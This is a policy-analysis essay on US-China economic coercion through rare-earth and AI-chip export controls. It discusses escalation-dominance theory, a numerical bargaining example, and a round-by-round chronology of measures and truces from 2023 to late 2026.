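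Feedback is how using a chokepoint changes its future strength. Each Chinese restriction strengthens support for mines and refineries elsewhere, whereas Chinese purchases of American chips help to pay for the next generation of those chips. This argument does not fit Camba's own question well, because if the United States pushed its controls to the limit, it would not sell China any chips. Chip controls also encourage the target to invest. Maggiori and his colleagues used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that the main effects on firms in targeted countries were on investment and research. Semiconductors were the means of pressure in 45 percent of the export-control cases they identified, and metals and minerals in 15 percent.

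Sustainability is a state's ability to bear the burdens of keeping a chokepoint. For China, Camba cites the pollution and rising costs of refining. For the United States, he cites the wealth of its technology companies and investors. He adds that the chip controls need allied coordination and American leadership. These may be harder to sustain than the money. In what he calls a "reversal shock", allied cooperation falters and China recovers some ground, but he expects such gains to be temporary.

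Smuggling and overseas rentals could limit the damage from chip controls for years. Camba considers smuggling too small to matter and cites a median estimate of about 140,000 processors in 2024, or 6 to 10 percent of China's computing power. Epoch AI's later estimates put smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Renting may matter even more. If all foreign supply had stopped at the end of 2025, China's share of the world's computing power would have fallen from about 9 percent to about 6 percent over 2026. Adding the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were expected to rent abroad in 2026 would raise the final figure to about 8.5 percent, although they were already renting some of that capacity when the year began. How long the chip controls remain effective therefore depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rental rule of November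 2026.

It is harder to judge whether fast AI progress makes a chip ban more or less damaging. Camba reports that the United States has about five times as much total computing power for training AI as China, and that the performance of leading American systems doubles roughly every nine months. If both countries' totals grew at that rate, a fivefold gap would put China about 21 months behind. The faster AI improves, the more a 21-month lead is worth. But fast progress also leaves less time for the damage from a ban to accumulate before AI systems become powerful enough to matter most. Better software lets both sides do more with the same chips, so the gap in computing power may not close, but a country with a fixed stock of chips could still reach a dangerous capability, though somewhat later than its rival.

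Political leaders may not wait for a chip ban, the slower weapon, to work. In the invented example, a leader who gives each year half the weight of the year before would count ten years of mineral damage as about 13 units and ten years of chip damage as about 4. A more patient leader, who gives each year nine-tenths of the weight of the one before, would count them as about 18 and 30. Impatience lowers the count for minerals by less than a third, because most of that damage comes early, but it lowers the count for chips more than sevenfold. A chip ban therefore puts much pressure on Chinese leaders only if they care about the more distant future. An American president has to care about it too, or a growing lead in computing power will not seem worth idle car plants this year.

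Camba is probably right that a well-enforced chip ban would do damage for longer than rare-earth restrictions would. But the side that can do longer-lasting damage can still give in first. Camba expects China's rare-earth leverage to fade, yet he notes that Beijing won a pause in the affiliates rule by threatening American industry.

### How self-protection spreads

A country that fears coercion can protect itself by making a cut-off less painful, for instance by subsidising suppliers at home. Clayton and colleagues use payment systems to show how this can leave everyone worse off. A payment system becomes more useful with each new member, so a single global one is efficient. But the state that controls it can demand concessions worth as much as membership, which leaves a member country no better off than if it had relied on its own system. In the simplest version of the model, the member's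 government responds by subsidising a domestic system and forbidding its banks to use the global one.

Each departure makes the shared system less useful to the remaining members and gives them another reason to leave. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in an earlier version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, called this a "fragmentation doom loop". The loop ends with every country using its own inferior system, and all are worse off than they would be without coercion or defences against it. Complete separation is an extreme result, and their general model predicts only a tendency towards it. Russia and China have built alternatives to SWIFT, but these are still poor substitutes.

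AI chips resemble payment systems mainly in their software, because each Chinese developer who moves to Huawei's tools makes it easier for the next to move. Nvidia loses that developer's contribution, but the loss is small for now because Nvidia has so many other users.

Rare earths may work the other way. When some customers leave Chinese refineries, those refineries have spare capacity and may lower their prices for the customers who stay. A European carmaker can then save money by remaining dependent while Japan and the United States pay for new plants. Governments are likely to build too little new capacity unless they agree to share the cost.

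Self-protection can also duplicate whole supply chains, as it has at Nexperia. Each half of the divided company is becoming harder to coerce, but has to build what the other half already had.

Protection need not go that far, because a buyer facing a near-monopoly gains a lot from its first alternative supplier. For the same reason, a state that uses its chokepoint too freely can lose most of its power while it still has most of the market. In the 2026 version of their paper, Clayton and colleagues conclude that such a state can benefit from making a binding commitment to limit its demands, because other countries then have less reason to leave.

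For the supplier of governed chips, this would mean promising to cut off a buyer for tampering but not over tariffs or Taiwan. Such a promise conflicts with using chip controls to hold China back. A buyer that expects to lose its supply anyway will build its own chips, whether or not it intends to tamper.

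## What escalation dominance requires and who is said to have it

When two states cut off each other's supplies, the one that can do more damage does not always win. It may care less about the issue than its opponent, or give in sooner when its own factories close. Cold War strategists studied this problem in relation to nuclear war, and commentators on the 2025 trade war borrowed their vocabulary.

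### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's contest

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs, from manoeuvres short of a crisis to nuclear exchanges that would destroy civilisation. He defined escalation dominance as a capacity that, other things being equal, gives one side "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". The advantages apply only to that region, so one side could dominate in conventional fighting and the other in limited nuclear strikes.

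Later writers usually require more. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, describes a superiority so great, across so many rungs of the escalation ladder, that the rival always expects to lose by escalating further. Miles (2018), in *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*, quotes Kahn's definition but explains why a partial advantage can be dangerous. If Russia expected to lose a conventional war against the United States but do better in a limited nuclear one, it would have a reason to use nuclear weapons. For Miles, true dominance means being able to fight at every level, or to win at a lower level even if the opponent escalates.

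The opponent also has to recognise the advantage. In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, RAND cites NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia. NATO gradually came close to escalation dominance, but Serbia gave in only after it saw that its air defences, NATO's bombing errors and the prospect of outside help had not weakened the alliance's resolve. RAND considers true dominance rare, because even a much weaker opponent usually has some way to escalate.

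A dominant side must also be willing to use its advantage. Miles warns that a weaker opponent can keep doing damage until it is completely defeated, and may gamble that the stronger side will make concessions rather than suffer that damage in order to win.

The economist Thomas Schelling focused on willingness. He saw escalation as a "competition in risk taking", a phrase Fitzsimmons quotes. Neither side in a nuclear crisis wants disaster, but each can make it more likely. The side willing to accept more of that risk may get its way even with weaker forces. A government that follows Kahn will try to improve its options at each step, while one that follows Schelling will worry more about how determined it looks.

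Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* explains that escalation dominance has no standard mathematical form and no agreed method of measurement, though it can serve as a rule of thumb. Two analysts can therefore accept the same facts and still disagree about who has it. Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, has written of "what game theorists call escalation dominance", according to China Daily's *Trade wars to cost US dearly, warns Peterson Institute researcher* (2025), but the term does not come from game theory.

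### A ladder of economic moves

An economic ladder for the United States and China might look like this, with the mildest step first.

| Step | What the United States could do | What China could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict one firm | Put a company on the Entity List | Ban exports to or from a single company |
| 2. Slow a key good | Require licences for an AI chip and delay them | Require licences for magnets and delay them |
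| 3. Reach into other countries | Extend controls to affiliates and foreign-made chips | Require licences for foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths |
| 4. Stop a key good | End all sales and rentals of AI chips | End all sales of magnets and heavy rare earths |
| 5. Combine chokepoints | Add design software, jet engines and the advanced chips in Chinese phones and cars | Add gallium, legacy chips, batteries and medicines |
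| 6. Attack finance and investment | Cut large Chinese banks off from the dollar | Sell US government debt and crack down on American companies in China |
| 7. General embargo | End almost all trade | End almost all trade |

Even the first step can hurt a large company. Fishman reports that Skydio, the largest American drone maker, had to ration batteries to one per drone after China imposed sanctions on it. By the end of 2025, China and the United States had each used or announced some version of the first three steps. They had also come close to the last step, skipping those in between, when each raised its tariffs on the other's goods to 125 percent in April 2025.

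The order is only approximate. RAND criticises the ladder metaphor because it is not always clear which of two different acts is more severe, and because "you cannot fall up a ladder", whereas states can escalate without meaning to. It prefers the image of climbing down a treacherous slope. Beijing may have escalated unintentionally in April 2025, when its licensing rules also caused a shortage of magnets that needed no licence.

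Higher steps on the escalation ladder tend to do more harm to the side that takes them. Chan's *Double-edged swords in the US-China Cold War* sorts economic weapons by how much they hurt each country. China sees critical minerals as a weapon that hurts the other side far more than itself, and the United States sees chip controls the same way. By contrast, a harsh crackdown on American companies in China would also scare off other foreign companies. Extreme tariffs on all Chinese goods were very costly for American buyers, and Chan describes them as an embargo the United States imposed on itself.

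Targets of economic pressure adapt between steps, which has no equivalent on Kahn's ladder, where a warning shot does not make the next missile less destructive. A first export control prompts the target to protect itself, so the next one may do less damage than planned. Fishman therefore advises against raising economic pressure gradually. But a government that skips the lower steps has fewer mild penalties for small violations.

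### A three-step example

A state can lose an exchange even if it has the advantage at most steps, as in this example with invented numbers. An enforcing state and a target state are in a dispute over an issue worth 5 to the enforcing state and 8 to the target, which is what each would lose by giving in. The two can exchange cut-offs at three steps, and each step adds the losses shown here.

| Step | Loss to the enforcing state | Loss to the target state |
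|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrictions on one firm | 1 | 2 |
| 2. A halt to one key good on each side | 6 | 3 |
| 3. A general embargo | 10 | 12 |

Before each step, one side warns the other, which can give in or refuse. If the other side refuses, the first must either take the step, which causes losses for both, or give in itself. Each side knows the other's numbers.

Solving such a game starts from the last step. If the enforcing state threatens a general embargo and the target refuses to comply, the enforcing state must choose between losing 10 by imposing the embargo and losing 5 by giving in, so it gives in. The target knows this and has no reason to fear the threat, even though it would lose 12 in an embargo. The target cannot credibly threaten an embargo either, because it would rather give up something worth 8 than lose 12. The threat of an embargo therefore does not affect the outcome.

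That leaves step two as the most severe threat that either side might carry out. If the target threatens it, the enforcing state will believe the threat, since the target would rather lose 3 by carrying it out than 8 by backing down. The enforcing state then gives in, because it loses 5 that way and would lose 6 by refusing. It cannot credibly make the same threat itself, because it would lose more by carrying it out than the issue is worth.

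Step one does not change the result. The enforcing state can bear the loss from restricting one of the target's firms, but the target will bear its own loss of 2 and then threaten step two. By the time the enforcing state gives in, it has lost a total of 6, one more than if it had given in at the start. Measured by damage alone, it had the advantage at both the first step and the last.

Now suppose the enforcing state builds stockpiles that reduce its loss at step two from 6 to 4. It would rather bear that loss than give in, so the target's threat stops working. If the target carries out the threat anyway, the result is a standoff, because neither state can make a believable threat of an embargo. A target that foresees this will probably stay at step one, because it would lose 3 by going further and gain nothing.

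The stockpiles keep the enforcing state from losing but do not let it win. To win, it would need a step that does more than 8 in damage to the target and less than 5 to itself. It could look for a weapon that does more damage to the target or less at home, or pick disputes in which the target has less at stake.

The target would give in if it were certain that an embargo would follow, since it would lose 12 from an embargo and 8 from giving in. The enforcing state cannot credibly promise an embargo, but in Schelling's contest it might let the dispute drift towards one. Leaving aside the losses at the lower steps, the enforcing state would accept at most an even chance of an embargo, because half of the 10 it would lose from one equals the 5 it would lose by backing down. The target would accept up to a two-thirds chance, because two-thirds of 12 is 8. The target can therefore also run the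 greater risk, and might use that to break the standoff.

Real governments do not know how much their opponents care about a dispute. A government that underestimates this may end up carrying out a threat it expected never to need, and both sides may then suffer losses that neither would have chosen.

### Five answers for the United States and China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought in April 2025 that the United States had the advantage in a tariff fight with China because it exported to China only about a fifth of what it imported from there, according to Reuters' *China's tariff retaliation a big mistake, says US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent*. If both sides kept raising tariffs, China would have fewer imports to tax and more sales to lose. Bessent told CNBC that Beijing was "playing with a pair of twos", Quartz reported. China's Commerce Ministry promised to "fight to the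 end".

In *Trade Wars Are Easy to Lose*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Posen drew the opposite conclusion from the same trade figures. When trade stops, a country with a trade surplus loses revenue, while a country with a deficit loses goods, some of which it does not make and cannot quickly buy elsewhere. China can also go beyond tariffs and withhold goods, from smartphones to medicines. Posen concluded that China had escalation dominance and that Washington should seek calmer relations until it depended less on Chinese supplies.

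On tariffs, the evidence supports Posen. The United States accounts for only about 13 percent of the world's imports, and China's total exports reached a record in 2025 even though its sales to America fell sharply. Chinese exporters found other customers more easily than American factories found other suppliers of magnets. An Econlib commentary suggests that the Trump administration shared a common misconception that exporters gain the most from trade, while economists think importers do.

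Chan believes that neither country has escalation dominance. Posen and Bessent were arguing about trade, but the rivalry also involves technology, cyberattacks and military power, and Chan sees "virtually no limit" to how far each side could go. He adds that leaders who are confident of winning become reckless. The breadth of the rivalry is a good reason to doubt that either side could win at every step, but Kahn's definition requires an advantage over only part of the ladder, and Chan's argument is a weaker reason to rule that out.

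Fishman thinks the United States has ample leverage but too little willingness to bear economic pain. He considers its strongest chokepoints, such as the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines, much harder to overcome than China's. He cites as precedent the 2018 cut-off of ZTE, which survived only because Xi Jinping personally asked Trump for a reprieve. But in Trump's second term, the White House repeatedly retreated from tariffs when markets fell. Fishman warns that accepting Posen's advice would in effect give Beijing a veto over American policy. He would rather prepare the public for sacrifices and reduce the pressures, such as high oil prices, that make presidents back down.

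Chris McGuire, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, makes this argument more concretely in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. China's magnet controls put American carmakers at risk of shutting down. McGuire says Washington could have responded by threatening to stop TSMC from making the advanced chips that the Chinese carmaker BYD uses in its driver-assistance systems. Each government could then have withdrawn its threat, leaving the restrictions on AI chips in place.

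Such a cut-off would hurt sooner than a ban on AI chips, because a carmaker needs new chips for every product it makes, as ZTE does. But nobody has tried one against a company like BYD. McGuire guesses that BYD could not last long without the chips. Taiwan would also have to accept the lost business and any Chinese retaliation.

In *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) argue that mutual vulnerability restrains both countries. They call this economic mutually assured destruction, after the nuclear stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Here, "destruction" means serious economic disruption. Even without equally strong weapons, the weaker side can deter the stronger if it can do enough economic damage.

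Natalucci and Rebucci test the idea that the United States and China are both vulnerable against the alternative that only the United States has real coercive power. If only the United States had it, China would give way or retaliate only symbolically, and companies would worry only about American restrictions. If both countries were vulnerable, each would retaliate in earnest, then suspend its measures but keep the laws behind them. The 2025 truce fits this second pattern. Natalucci and Rebucci also measured how often companies around the world mentioned each country's export restrictions on earnings calls. American technology controls dominated until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 mentions of Chinese rare-earth controls were only a few percentage points behind.

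This evidence counts strongly against the American dominance Bessent described. It is less useful for deciding between mutual vulnerability and Posen's view that China is dominant, because a dominant China would also have retaliated forcefully and alarmed companies, and might have suspended its newest controls in return for concessions. The two views differ on whether China has to fear American retaliation. China's willingness to suspend its October 2025 rules suggests that it saw some advantage in a truce, but doesn't show how much it feared further escalation.

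### Facts, time horizons and definitions

Trade figures for 2025 help settle the disagreement between Bessent and Posen over whether customers or suppliers are easier to replace. There is much less evidence on how quickly China would suffer if Washington used its strongest economic weapons. Baldwin (2026), in *When Trump Met Escalation Dominance*, argues that Chinese controls worked better than American ones because chip buyers can find workarounds, while many users of rare-earth magnets cannot. Fishman's ZTE example suggests the opposite. Both may be right, since smuggling chips and renting them abroad help AI companies more than similar workarounds would have helped a phone maker that needed millions of components at once.

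Analysts also differ over how long each side's advantage will last. Posen's advice to wait until the United States is less dependent implies that China's advantage is temporary. Fishman also emphasises how long each chokepoint will last, and Camba argues that chip controls will do damage for longer than rare-earth controls. China could therefore win an exchange that lasts a few months but lose one that lasts five years. Natalucci and Rebucci expect neither side to escape its dependence for several years, so they forecast a period of "unstable stability" with occasional flare-ups. That period could end if the United States became independent in rare earths or China made chips as good as Western ones.

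Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, also believe that the West still leads at the most important chokepoints, but they see the gap narrowing in some areas. They argue that American controls speed up China's search for alternatives, while frequent policy changes in Washington waste the time the controls are supposed to gain. If they are right, waiting would not necessarily favour the United States, even if its chokepoints would otherwise last longer.

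The remaining disagreements are about what the term means. McGuire says the United States has escalation dominance but has been unwilling to use it, and that this has "reversed the dynamics". But if dominance requires the other side to expect defeat, a weapon nobody expects Washington to use does not provide it. Fishman more clearly separates leverage from political will. Baldwin includes endurance in the definition and concludes that the United States lacked dominance in both tariffs and export controls, because China could bear the pain longer. But if the only evidence of dominance is that one side gave way, the term does not explain why it did. RAND likewise argues that saying NATO had dominance in Kosovo does not explain how it won.

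Washington's will could also change faster than its dependence on Chinese magnets. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, US technology controls as of December 2026 could move toward deal-making with China or toward strict enforcement, but something in between is more likely. The next test may come soon, because the truce expires in January and a November summit in Shenzhen ended without extending it, according to The Straits Times' *The chip war’s next battleground* (2026).

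Kahn's narrower definition probably fits the evidence best. China seems to have had an advantage in the middle of the ladder in 2025, because it could stop factories quickly by delaying licences and Washington was not prepared to wait. The United States may have an advantage higher up, where it could cut off large banks or the chips that Chinese phone makers and carmakers need, but it has not shown that it would bear the retaliation. In the three-step example, the enforcing state was similarly stronger at the top of the ladder, but this did not help it.

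### Do the objections from nuclear strategy apply to trade?

Fitzsimmons raised five objections to making escalation dominance the aim of American nuclear strategy. The first is that the opponent may care more about the outcome. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might believe that their regime's survival depended on winning, while American interests would be more abstract. This objection largely applies to trade too. In the three-step example, the target could hold out at step two partly because the issue was worth 8 to it. A state that tampered with chips to finish a secret military project might care more about keeping the results than the enforcing state did about punishing it.

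Fitzsimmons also objects that escalation dominance requires both sides to recognise one side's superiority, and that America's conventional military lead over China and Russia has become too small for that. Economic strength is even harder to assess than military strength. Published estimates of what losing neodymium would cost the United States differ by a factor of more than 1,500, yet in April 2025 both governments spoke as if they were sure to win. But economic rivals can correct such mistakes more easily than nuclear rivals can. A government can impose a control, see which factories stop and then suspend it, as both sides did in 2025. Fitzsimmons's objection is therefore strongest at the start of an economic conflict and for steps nobody has yet tried.

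His next concern is stress and misperception. Leaders in a nuclear crisis may have hours to decide, while leaders in a trade conflict usually have weeks, but they can still misread each other. RAND describes how NATO fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target in Bosnia in 1995 because they suited the task, but Serbian leaders took their use as a major escalation. The American affiliates rule of September 2025 may have caused a similar misunderstanding. McGuire welcomed it as a sensible way to close a loophole. Ten days later, China responded with its most comprehensive export controls to that date. Beijing may equally have understood the rule and wanted an excuse to use controls it had already prepared.

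Fitzsimmons adds that cyber and space weapons have made it harder to rank hostile acts by severity. Governments face the same difficulty in trade. Beijing might consider losing one large bank's access to dollars worse than a ban on AI chips, while Washington might see the two as roughly equal. A response that one government intends as proportionate can then look like escalation to the other.

His last objection is that announcing a policy of dominance frightens rivals and encourages an arms race. Miles agrees that dominance can destabilise relations over the long run, because two rivals cannot both have it. The objection is stronger in trade, because a rival can eliminate a chokepoint by building enough refineries or chip plants of its own, whereas a nuclear missile remains dangerous even after the rival builds one. A state that announces its intention to dominate gives its rival a reason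 to build that capacity.

Nuclear and economic escalation also differ in their most severe steps. A full nuclear exchange would be irreversible, so the fear of reaching it restrains both sides at lower steps. A general embargo would be extremely expensive, but governments could lift it. The embargo-like tariffs of 2025 lasted only about a month. A general embargo is therefore easier to try than a full nuclear exchange, and probably a weaker deterrent.

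Miles answers Fitzsimmons by recommending that the United States seek dominance only against opponents that lack the economic means to compete, such as North Korea. Against China and Russia he recommends flexible response, which means having enough options at different levels to make the opponent doubt that it would win by escalating, though not necessarily enough to convince it that it would lose.

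The same distinction is useful for governed chips. The United States and its allies could probably prevail at every relevant step against a small country that imports the chips and controls no chokepoint. Against China, stockpiles and alternative suppliers could realistically remove Beijing's confidence that retaliation would work, but they would not ensure that China gave in.

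## What happened when both sides used their chokepoints, 2023 to 2026

Between mid-2023 and late 2026, the United States and China went through at least seven rounds of economic pressure. China's mineral controls did not undo any American chip rule while Joe Biden was president, but in 2025 they helped reverse several measures that Donald Trump's administration had adopted only weeks or months earlier. In November 2026 Washington issued a major new chip rule anyway, and by early December China had publicly responded only with warnings.

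| Round | Opening move | Reply | Delay | What the two sides gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Dutch licences for chipmaking machines | Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days | Nothing |
| December 2024 | US controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 day | Nothing for 11 months |
| April 2025 | US tariffs | Chinese tariffs, and licences for seven rare earths | 2 days | Most of the new tariffs |
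| May 2025 | Slow Chinese approval of magnet exports | US curbs on chip-design software | About 2 weeks | The software curbs and some of the Chinese delays |
| Autumn 2025 | US affiliates rule | Chinese ban on Nexperia's exports, then the wide rare-earth rule | 5 days, then 10 | Both sides suspended or eased these measures |
| June 2026 | Pentagon list of Chinese companies | Chinese controls on ten US companies | Up to 3 weeks | Nothing known |
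| November 2026 | US rule on rented chips | Warnings | 1 day | Nothing |

### Gallium and germanium under Biden

On 30 June 2023 the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, announced that ASML would need licences to export more models of its lithography machines. On 3 July China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences from 1 August. Its exports of both metals fell to zero in August and resumed once the Commerce Ministry had approved the first applications. Neither the Dutch nor the Americans withdrew any controls. Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October, and three days later China announced that exports of some kinds of graphite, which is used in batteries, would require permits.

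The next exchange was faster and harsher. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and added 140 companies to the Entity List. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day with *MOFCOM Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which prohibits exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. It also bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the United States, and requires stricter checks on graphite. Beijing probably had the notice ready, since officials could hardly have written it overnight.

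The ban did not change US policy. USGS had estimated that the losses would be small, and American buyers were getting gallium and germanium through other countries. Biden also left office seven weeks later, so his administration had little time to reconsider.

### Tariffs, magnets and design software

Trump announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025. Two days later China matched the new American rate and began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By the middle of the month each country had raised its new tariff on the other's goods to 125 percent. Trump's earlier 20 percent tariff over the fentanyl trade brought the American total to 145 percent. On 12 May, in Geneva, both sides cut their rates by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The equal cuts suggest that neither government wanted an effective embargo for long. They are weak evidence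 of how much leverage the magnet controls gave China, because tariffs that high were hurting companies in both countries anyway.

China kept its rare-earth licensing requirement after the Geneva deal, and American officials soon complained that it was approving too few exports. In late May the Commerce Department told the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to stop selling to China without a licence. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London a few days later. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July, and Chinese magnet exports recovered over the summer.

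This trade of software for magnets supports the view that each side can hurt the other, but it was less even than it looked, because China kept its licensing system and could slow approvals again without changing any rule. The April licensing requirement also did more harm than the better-known controls of October 2025. Japan's trade promotion agency judged from companies' enquiries that the requirement had affected them most that year, according to the Japanese trade site Asiatopro.

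In July Washington also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which it had restricted in April. Commerce Secretary Lutnick publicly linked this to the magnet deal. If he was right, China had used its leverage over minerals to get a restriction on an AI chip reversed. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, and Trump may have approved them without pressure from Beijing.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

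The United States issued the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed ones, on 29 September 2025. China banned Nexperia's exports on 4 October, responding as much to the Dutch seizure of control of the company as to the American rule. On 9 October China issued its broad rare-earth rule in a package of six announcements, which also covered superhard materials and technology. A package this broad probably took more than ten days to prepare, so the affiliates rule may have determined its timing more than its contents.

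Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software, both from 1 November. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to the truce. China suspended the six announcements from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 9 November 2025, it also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, dropped the threatened tariff and halved the fentanyl tariff.

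This round shows most clearly that counter-leverage can reverse an American measure. The United States gave up the affiliates rule after it had been in force for six weeks, while China suspended most of its October controls before they took effect.

Even so, Beijing did not get everything a dominant power might have demanded. The American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and the Entity List stayed in force. Beijing may never have asked for their removal, or Washington may have refused. It is also unclear which American threat mattered to China, because Washington set aside the affiliates rule and the 100 percent tariff together. The truce mainly undid the escalation of the previous six weeks.

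The American measures rolled back in the 2025 rounds were all recent. The tariffs and the software curbs had each lasted about five weeks, the affiliates rule six weeks and the H20 restriction three months. A penalty for tampering with chips would also be new when Washington imposed it.

### Limited replies in the summer of 2026

Trump and Xi reaffirmed the truce at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Within weeks the Pentagon added dozens of Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of firms it says support China's military. On 22 June China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and banned 46 from selling to its government (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*).

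The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are central to American plans to escape dependence on China. The Pentagon is the largest shareholder in MP Materials, and the US government bought a tenth of USA Rare Earth in January 2026. But one analyst Kok interviewed thought the ten companies relied little on China. Some companies on the procurement list were arms makers that American law already bars from selling weapons to China. Another analyst pointed out that China had spared Nvidia.

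*US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that the order also bars anyone in any country from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the ten companies, and calls the controls one of the most significant escalations since Busan. China had therefore brought back a narrow version of the extraterritorial controls it had suspended in November 2025. Both descriptions of the June reply seem fair, since it was new in kind but did little immediate damage.

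China used the same approach on 5 August, after the US Federal Communications Commission had restricted Chinese drones, routers, testing laboratories and undersea cables, among other things. Beijing tightened its controls on drone exports to the United States, penalised six American organisations and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily reported that the Commerce Ministry called these steps "overall restrained" and threatened more if the American restrictions continued.

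China did not retaliate at the time against other American moves that summer. On 4 June the ministry only protested when the US Commerce Department moved to close loopholes in its chip controls, Global Times reported. *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026) reports that China condemned the tariffs in late July but held off on retaliating. So China usually answered blacklists and import bans with similar penalties on American companies, but it only protested the chip rule, five months before the larger test in November. It did not bring back the broad mineral controls in any of these cases.

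### The chip rule of November 2026

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a two-month extension and said he wanted to see whether the two countries could reach "a bigger deal" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but too few other farm goods. The governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. On 9 November, three days after their negotiators held a video call, both sides formally extended their suspensions (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

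A week later, on 16 November, BIS released its rule on rented chips, and Trump left for Asia the same day. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders were conspicuously friendly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

On 17 November, before the meeting, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as Global Times reported. The Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion". Neither ministry named a countermeasure or set a deadline, so Beijing could decide later which US actions would trigger a response.

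The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony still had ten days to run, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Instead, it extended the suspension on 24 November. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped to meet a pledge from the May summit. The Straits Times saw both as gestures of patience but found no evidence of a link to Washington's decisions.

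Within a day, on 25 November, Washington proposed new tariffs of 15 to 20 percent on 14 economies, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China faces the top rate. Its Commerce Ministry objected and reserved the right to respond, but welcomed the exemption of goods covered by the planned $30 billion deal, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

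### When the suspensions end

Reports differ on when the mineral suspension ends. The Straits Times wrote that the extension aligned the suspension with the parts of the truce that expire on 10 January 2027. But Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the Commerce Ministry's dates as 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027.

| Suspended measure | Government | Last day of suspension |
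|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth and related controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 US companies and penalties on 11 others | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Special port fees on US-linked ships | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and stricter graphite checks | China | 27 January 2027 |

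The American date comes from BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Most of the Chinese dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

The 17-day gap between the suspensions' end dates may not be deliberate, since the original suspensions, announced in November 2025, also ended 17 days apart and China added two months to each. The gap could still be useful to China, which could see how the January talks ended before deciding about gallium.

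The suspensions are also narrower than they sound. Exporters still have to apply for a licence to send dual-use goods to the 16 American companies, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exports of gallium, germanium and antimony also still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The ten companies that China penalised in June 2026 are not among the 16, whose controls date from April 2025.

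Temporary suspensions make it easier to resume the conflict. A government normally has to decide to carry out a threat and take the blame for it, but the affiliates rule and most of the Chinese measures will return in January unless officials act to stop them. Each government can therefore escalate by doing nothing, and both could do so unintentionally if talks ran late.

### Why did China hold back in November?

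Chinese experts say that Beijing is waiting to see how much damage the rule does. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that the response would depend on how the rule affected China's interests, especially its companies, and that "we do have many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but still had a "re-escalation switch".

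This explanation fits how the rule works. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until mid-January and could still revise the rule. Until BIS grants or refuses some licences, Beijing cannot know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose. But experts close to the government would probably give the same explanation if Beijing were afraid to retaliate, because admitting fear would weaken its position.

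Summit timing explains the first few days of silence well, because Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week and a mineral ban would have spoiled the summit. It is a weaker explanation for the longer silence, even with another meeting due in December. In October 2025, Beijing announced its widest controls only three weeks before the Busan summit, presumably to have more to bargain with.

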